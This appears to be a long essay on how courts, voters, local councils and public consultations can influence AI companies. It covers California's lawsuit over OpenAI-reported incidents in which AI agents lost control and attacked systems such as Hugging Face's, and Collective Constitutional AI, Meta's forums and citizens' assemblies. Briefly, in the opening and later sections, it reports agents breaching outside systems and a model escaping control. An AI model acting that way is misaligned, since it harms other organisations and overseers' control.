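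International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, so they shouldn't be read as 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The introduction to the complaint doesn't define a loss of control, which could mean anything from one agent reading a web page it shouldn't have to hundreds of agents stealing credentials. It also doesn't give the number of tests OpenAI ran, and 80 failures in a thousand tests would be a much higher rate than 80 in ten million.

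The number also can't be compared directly with the roughly 100 organisations OpenAI has notified, since one incident can affect several organisations and another might affect none. A separate lawsuit cites even larger figures. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits write that, according to news reports, companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. These figures cover several companies and events still under investigation.

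California says it can't be more precise because OpenAI wouldn't give it enough information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office said OpenAI didn't answer its detailed questions about the incidents.

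OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. But it supports investigating the other companies more than it supports leaving OpenAI alone, and the four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

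### What a court could do

A court can force information out of a company and then use it to decide whether the company must change, whereas METR's investigators could only ask to be invited back. In a lawsuit like California's, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. If OpenAI refused to hand over its records of the 80 incidents, the state could ask the judge to order it to, and the judge could penalise OpenAI for disobeying. OpenAI could object that a request was too broad or would expose trade secrets, but the judge would decide.

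The public wouldn't automatically see what the state obtained. Judges often issue protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers use sensitive documents but not publish them. Some of the material would probably come out if the lawyers used it at a trial. If the case settled, much of it could stay private unless the state insisted on publication. Minnesota did so when it settled with tobacco companies in 1998, and the public gained access to millions of pages of the companies' internal documents.

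If the state won, the judge could issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. For example, the judge could require OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the internet, or to have someone independent check its test environments before each large experiment. A court can hold a company that disobeys an injunction in contempt and fine it. The state could also ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply during the case, but it would have to persuade the judge that waiting was too dangerous.

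The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it gained through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, they counted misleading marketing communications, and the penalties came to about $302 million. OpenAI's customers in California far outnumber the pelvic mesh brochures, so the potential penalty depends heavily on which statements a court finds misleading and how it counts them.

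Suing OpenAI is politically difficult for California. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends so much on an industry may be tempted to settle cheaply. A county with no AI companies would have less to lose by suing but fewer lawyers to handle the case.

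The nonprofits' case shows another way for outsiders to go to court. The complaint cites articles from *The New York Times*, BBC News and ABC News to support its account of the incidents. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Most people who read about the attacks and felt less safe couldn't sue on that ground alone.

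Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. The suits concern what the chatbot said to its users, so they aren't evidence of what the agents' attacks led to. They do show that state officials can use ordinary consumer law against an AI company while Congress is still debating a new law.

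### What the public wants, and what it got

Surveys measure fairly well how worried people are about AI and which policies they prefer. But worried people may not have a policy in mind, and those who do may be unable to get it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a newer AP-NORC poll, cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), 64% said that AI was moving "too fast".

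In a 2025 study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This is more useful to a legislator than knowing that people think AI is moving too fast, because it indicates what they want done about it. The question also included a trade-off, so the answer is better evidence of a preference than a general expression of concern. But Gallup didn't ask about a particular law, or whether people would vote against a candidate who opposed one.

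The Pew and Gallup surveys came before the incidents, so the Hugging Face attack wasn't why most Americans who favoured safety rules did so. The AP-NORC poll used a different question, so comparing it with the earlier surveys doesn't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. At most, the disclosures gave people a vivid reason for a view many already held.

Federal policy remains far from that view. Public opinion may have more influence in California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws, but legislators there wrote them before the attack. A majority in a survey can't decide policy itself, so it has to work through the people who can.

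Elections are supposed to connect the two. Voters could respond on 3 November, but they were choosing candidates, not AI policies. Someone who wanted stricter AI rules might have voted for a candidate who opposed such rules but shared their views on taxes or abortion. The new Congress also doesn't convene until January 2027, so the vote can't explain any of the federal actions in the table.

An earlier election in Georgia shows how much this delay can matter. In November 2025, after electricity bills had risen several times, voters replaced two members of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates the main power company. Data centres had been an important issue in the campaign. The new members would vote on later decisions, but the old commission made the largest one in December, before they took office, when it approved an enormous expansion of the company's generating capacity,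 mostly to supply data centres.

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, but in these two examples the side that wants lighter regulation had about six times as much money.

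These donors were spending well before July, so their money wasn't a response to the incidents. The spending also doesn't prove that they changed the result, since donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. But it can get legislators' attention. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor Hawley's bill knows that a well-funded group could run advertisements against them in their next election, and that most voters who told Gallup they wanted safety rules won't be following the bill.

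### Where residents can refuse a permit

People have had more success stopping data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A company that wants to build one often needs a city council or county board to rezone the land or grant a permit. Residents speak at a public hearing before the members vote, and if enough members vote no, the company can't build there. The members usually live nearby and may face the same residents at the next election.

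According to Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, they blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

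These counts are good evidence that opposition is common and sometimes succeeds. The dollar figures are less reliable, because they include delays that may prove short and depend on what companies said they would spend. A company may also cancel for financial reasons after residents have objected. Still, it is easy to check whether a council voted no. There is no comparable list of AI models that the public has blocked.

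Residents often win these votes without knowing much about the project. Companies commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing their plans with them, and some agreements hide even the name of the company that will use the building. In 2025, researchers at the University of Mary Washington reported that 25 of 31 local governments they examined in Virginia had signed such agreements for data centres. Companies say they need secrecy to stop competitors from learning their plans or landowners from raising prices. By the time residents hear about the project, officials may have been negotiating for months.

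Residents of Tucson, Arizona, opposed a large campus called Project Blue. County officials had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in June 2025 the county's board narrowly approved selling and rezoning the land without publicly naming the company behind the project. In July, local journalists found Amazon's name in a county document. Residents packed public meetings, many of them worried about the desert city's water. The builders needed the city to annex the site so they could get city water, but on 6 August the city council voted unanimously against it.

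Disclosure probably contributed to that vote. Residents could see estimates of how much water and electricity the campus would use, and the earlier secrecy made them angrier. But they opposed the project before they learned that Amazon was behind it, so the company's name probably mattered less than the estimates and the chance to pressure people with a vote. The builders then switched to a design that needed much less water and continued the project outside the city. That December, state regulators approved its electricity supply agreement.

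In St Charles, Missouri, residents fought a proposed data centre whose future user was kept secret. The builder withdrew its application in August 2025, and the city council banned new data centres for a year. Residents never got the information they wanted, but the council could refuse to act without it. Readers of a redacted METR report may be just as dissatisfied, but they have no one they can ask to refuse approval.

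A local council can refuse a permit over noise, water, traffic or land use, but it generally can't require a company to monitor its agents better as a condition of getting one. A company that is refused can look for another county that wants the tax revenue. If enough places refuse, building data centers may become slower and more expensive, which could affect how quickly companies can train new models. But the people of St Charles couldn't have used their vote to stop an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't need a permit to run it.

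## Do public consultations on AI give the public a say?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have consulted thousands of members of the public about how chatbots and AI agents should behave.

### Being heard and having power

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) remains the best-known way to classify public participation. Arnstein, who had worked on the subject at the US housing department, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power people had over the result.

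On the bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials only want to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. Arnstein called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may get a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). A company that publishes a system card is informing people, and one that asks them how polite its chatbot should be is consulting them. If the company couldn't release a model without the agreement of a citizens' panel, the panel would have delegated power.

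Critics object to ranking all participation by power. Ibercivis, a Spanish citizen science foundation, points out that Arnstein used value-laden terms and treated every rung below full citizen control as worthy of criticism. A birdwatcher who sends her sightings to a research project may not want to run it. Consultation can also improve a product without giving anyone power, for instance if blind users explain why they can't use it. Control by one group can also be unfair to others. If a thousand Americans controlled a chatbot, its users in Kenya would have no more say than before. Arnstein favoured citizen control but listed arguments against it, including its cost.

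The ladder is therefore useful for judging whether participants could have made a company do something it didn't want to do, but it is a poor guide to whether the consultation was worth holding.

### What the companies asked

| Exercise | Who took part | What organisers told them about AI | How organisers combined the answers | What the company says it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | Depended on the team | Depended on the team | Set up a team to collect public input |
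| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | A short description of chatbots, with answers to common questions | Votes on statements | One added principle for Claude 3 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Briefing papers, videos and expert panels | Surveys before and after discussion | Notifications, chatbot memory and a neutral default style |
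| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Examples of chatbot replies | Rankings, then internal review | Some rules for model behaviour |
| Industry forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Briefing materials and expert panels | Surveys before and after discussion | Nothing specific |

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of choosing rules for AI. It suggested questions such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, but teams could write their own. OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But the grants covered only how models behave, which OpenAI said it could test by comparing different versions of a model. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

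Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten. One team built a chatbot that talked people through difficult situations and summarised their values on cards for them to check. Another gave people tokens to divide among statements to show how strongly they felt. A third produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information.

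The teams also found problems, which OpenAI described in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). People's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Some teams found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. OpenAI promised to build a system for using public input, but did not name any rule it had changed because of the grants.

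### Training a model on the public's rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on what the public told them. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot learns from those choices which replies to prefer.

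*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, for which a survey company recruited 1,002 Americans to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The company's data did not let the team match them by race. People could take part only if they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The team added this condition because pilot versions had attracted spam, but the condition also excluded people who don't follow the technology and might still be affected by it.

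Participants read in the instructions that they would help choose rules for a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and code, and help with scientific research, and that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The team did not show them examples of the model's behaviour, but later suggested that future organisers do so.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team started the list with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

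After moderation, 275 statements remained. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as ideas they could not put into practice by changing the constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic delay a model until outsiders had tested it, because a chatbot can't carry out that demand by choosing between two replies.

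To choose among the remaining statements, the team first used the voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then gave each statement s a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC), by multiplying together the estimated chance that a member of each group g would agree with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would go into the public constitution. The team set the cut-off to give that constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

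*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but describes it as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because the smaller opinion group could block a statement that most people liked. But a minority that the software had not identified as a group, such as deaf people, had no such protection. The method also left out the most divisive questions. It excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution did not address a choice that many political arguments are about.

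Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was a list of 75 principles, about half of which shared ideas with Anthropic's own. The public's list emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. Some of its principles are hard to apply, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

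### Did the public's model behave differently?

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random starting conditions. Any consistent difference between the two models should therefore come from the principles.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
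| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, which depend on how often one side beats the other. Anthropic's version led by 22 points on harmlessness, which means raters preferred it only about 53% of the time. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant, though Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent overall.

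The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about access. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to give a view. But the public's model also refused to write a scary story about death, probably because of a principle favoring the "least scary" response, which the participants who supported it may not have meant to apply to scary stories.

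Training on the public's principles made the model's answers to opinion surveys less like the American public's. The match fell by two or three percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think the model matched less well because it more often declined to give opinions. People who want an impartial chatbot don't necessarily want one that shares their politics, so the weaker match isn't a failure.

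The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it noticeably less capable, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how far such models follow a particular principle.

Huang and colleagues report no change to any Claude model that customers could use. However, Anthropic wrote in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle informed by the public process, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The participants therefore had some influence on a real product, but Anthropic decided which of their 75 principles to use.

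### A weekend with Meta

Since 2022, Meta has held "Community Forums", in which a sample of the public learns about a subject, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one held over a weekend in October 2023.

Meta chose the four countries. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people there and invited 3,974 who were interested, of whom 1,545 took part. A comparison group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without joining the discussions. The agenda listed 38 proposals about chatbots, with arguments for and against each. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should use emotional cues and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with one. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials,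 which gave participants much more help than the short instructions in Anthropic's experiment did.

Chang and colleagues say the results apply to the general population of each country because they weighted the answers by characteristics such as age and education. But weighting can't fully correct for who is willing to spend a weekend talking about AI. Nearly 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, while a Pew survey that July found that about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but the size of the gap suggests that the participants had more experience with such tools than the general population.

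After the discussions, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. People may have learned more about AI's benefits, but the result is also convenient for Meta, which sells AI products. The forum's questions gave participants little reason to discuss whether Meta should be building more powerful models at all.

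In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the results guided its use of notifications, helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents, and informed its approach to chatbot memory. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta probably wanted to offer this feature anyway, so it is hard to tell what the forum changed. Stronger evidence would be a popular product that Meta dropped or altered, to its own disadvantage, because participants disliked it. Meta gives no such example.

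Meta held another forum in 2024 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Afterwards, it promised to tell the public more about how it used the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The lab also planned calls with past participants to explain how Meta had responded. Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for a forum on AI agents in November 2025. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but more comfortable if a person had to give final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these views but doesn't name any changes the six companies made as a result.

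The most recent report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) covers a Meta forum in which 319 Americans discussed wearable AI devices. It appeared in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

### OpenAI asks again

OpenAI's 2025 exercise linked the public's answers more clearly to the company's rules. It concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices, but they did not read the Model Spec itself (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

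OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

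The reviewers had some good reasons to overrule participants. A participant who judges one political message at a time may not consider what would happen if someone used a chatbot to send a million of them. But OpenAI did not raise this concern with the participants and ask them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, so it cannot be sure it understood what they meant. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules, which take priority over customers' and users' instructions.

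### Who set the agenda?

The companies chose the subject of every consultation. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could write their own statements, and OpenAI's grant teams could write their own questions, but only about how a model should behave. None of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should train a model, when it should release one or how fast it should proceed, and none required the company to accept the result.

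Starting with behaviour is reasonable because most people can judge whether a chatbot's reply is rude or misleading, and a company can test a new rule quickly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from them. OpenAI itself, in its call for grant proposals, warned about "participation washing", consulting people mainly to make a decision look democratic.

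On Arnstein's ladder, these exercises count as consultation. Some changed a product or a rule, but participants had no power to insist on the changes. Meta, for example, could ignore anyone who told it that chatbots shouldn't remember conversations.

### What Ireland did differently

Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, with a judge as chair and 99 other members chosen by a polling company to reflect the adult population. Its first subject was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. The members spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the ban. In April 2017, 64% of those voting supported legal abortion for any reason, though they differed over the time limit.

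The assembly's members could influence the law but not change it, because only voters can amend Ireland's constitution. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report, and the government then called a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of those who voted chose to remove the ban.

Parliament had chosen the subject, just as Meta chose its own. But the politicians could not ignore the recommendation privately, and if they acted on it, the public had the final word. In 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that came out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the proposed wording.

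When a citizens' assembly has no binding vote, political leaders can reject or weaken its proposals, much as a company can after a consultation. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter". He then rejected some of them, and the law parliament passed in 2021 weakened others.

California might be a good place to try the Irish approach on frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, and its voters can already pass laws by ballot initiative. A citizens' assembly could spend several months on a question such as when a developer must stop an experiment, and the state could put the assembly's proposal on the ballot. AI companies could spend heavily against it, but they would have to persuade voters in public.

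### Too technical, too fast or too global?

Most people can't tell whether a test environment is secure, but they could still decide whether an experiment should go ahead. The Irish members did not need training in obstetrics to hear from experts and then judge a question that medical knowledge alone could not settle. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes that the public set the goals for AI and experts work out rules to achieve them. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave evaluators to judge whether a model exceeds that level.

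A citizens' assembly works only if the experts can explain their evidence to it. An assembly that read only the redacted version of METR's report on Anthropic could not judge it much better than other readers. Members could see more if they promised confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do in trade secret cases. The wider public would then have to trust the members, but at least neither the company nor the government would have picked them for their views.

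A more serious problem is that consultations are slower than AI development. Eighteen months passed between the Irish assembly's first weekend on abortion and the referendum, long enough for a developer to replace the model under discussion more than once. OpenAI's September pause in training was over within two weeks. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project similarly warns that companies are deploying AI agents, and so in effect making the decisions, while everyone else is still debating.

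An assembly can't review every release, but it could set rules in advance. If it had recommended that an independent body approve any restart after a model escapes, and the state had made that law, nobody would have needed to reconvene the members in September. They could meet every year or two to revise the rules, which would also help the rules keep up with public opinion, since OpenAI's grant teams found that it can change. Discussion doesn't have to be slow, as Meta's forum took a single weekend, but recruiting people, preparing fair materials and passing a law take longer.

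The final objection is that a frontier model affects people everywhere, while an assembly usually represents one state or country. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five ways to involve citizens globally. In one, organisers would draw a core assembly by lottery from many countries, and communities would hold their own assemblies alongside it. In another, local groups would follow a common plan and combine their findings in a global report. Meta's earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds drew more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, so the practical difficulties can be managed.

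A global citizens' assembly is much harder to give power to than a national or regional one, because there is no world government to carry out its recommendations. The EU, for example, could require the European Commission to consult a standing citizens' assembly about when to order a model off the market, and to explain publicly whenever it rejected the assembly's advice. Europeans could then influence which models OpenAI may sell in the EU, though they would still have no vote on what the company does in San Francisco.
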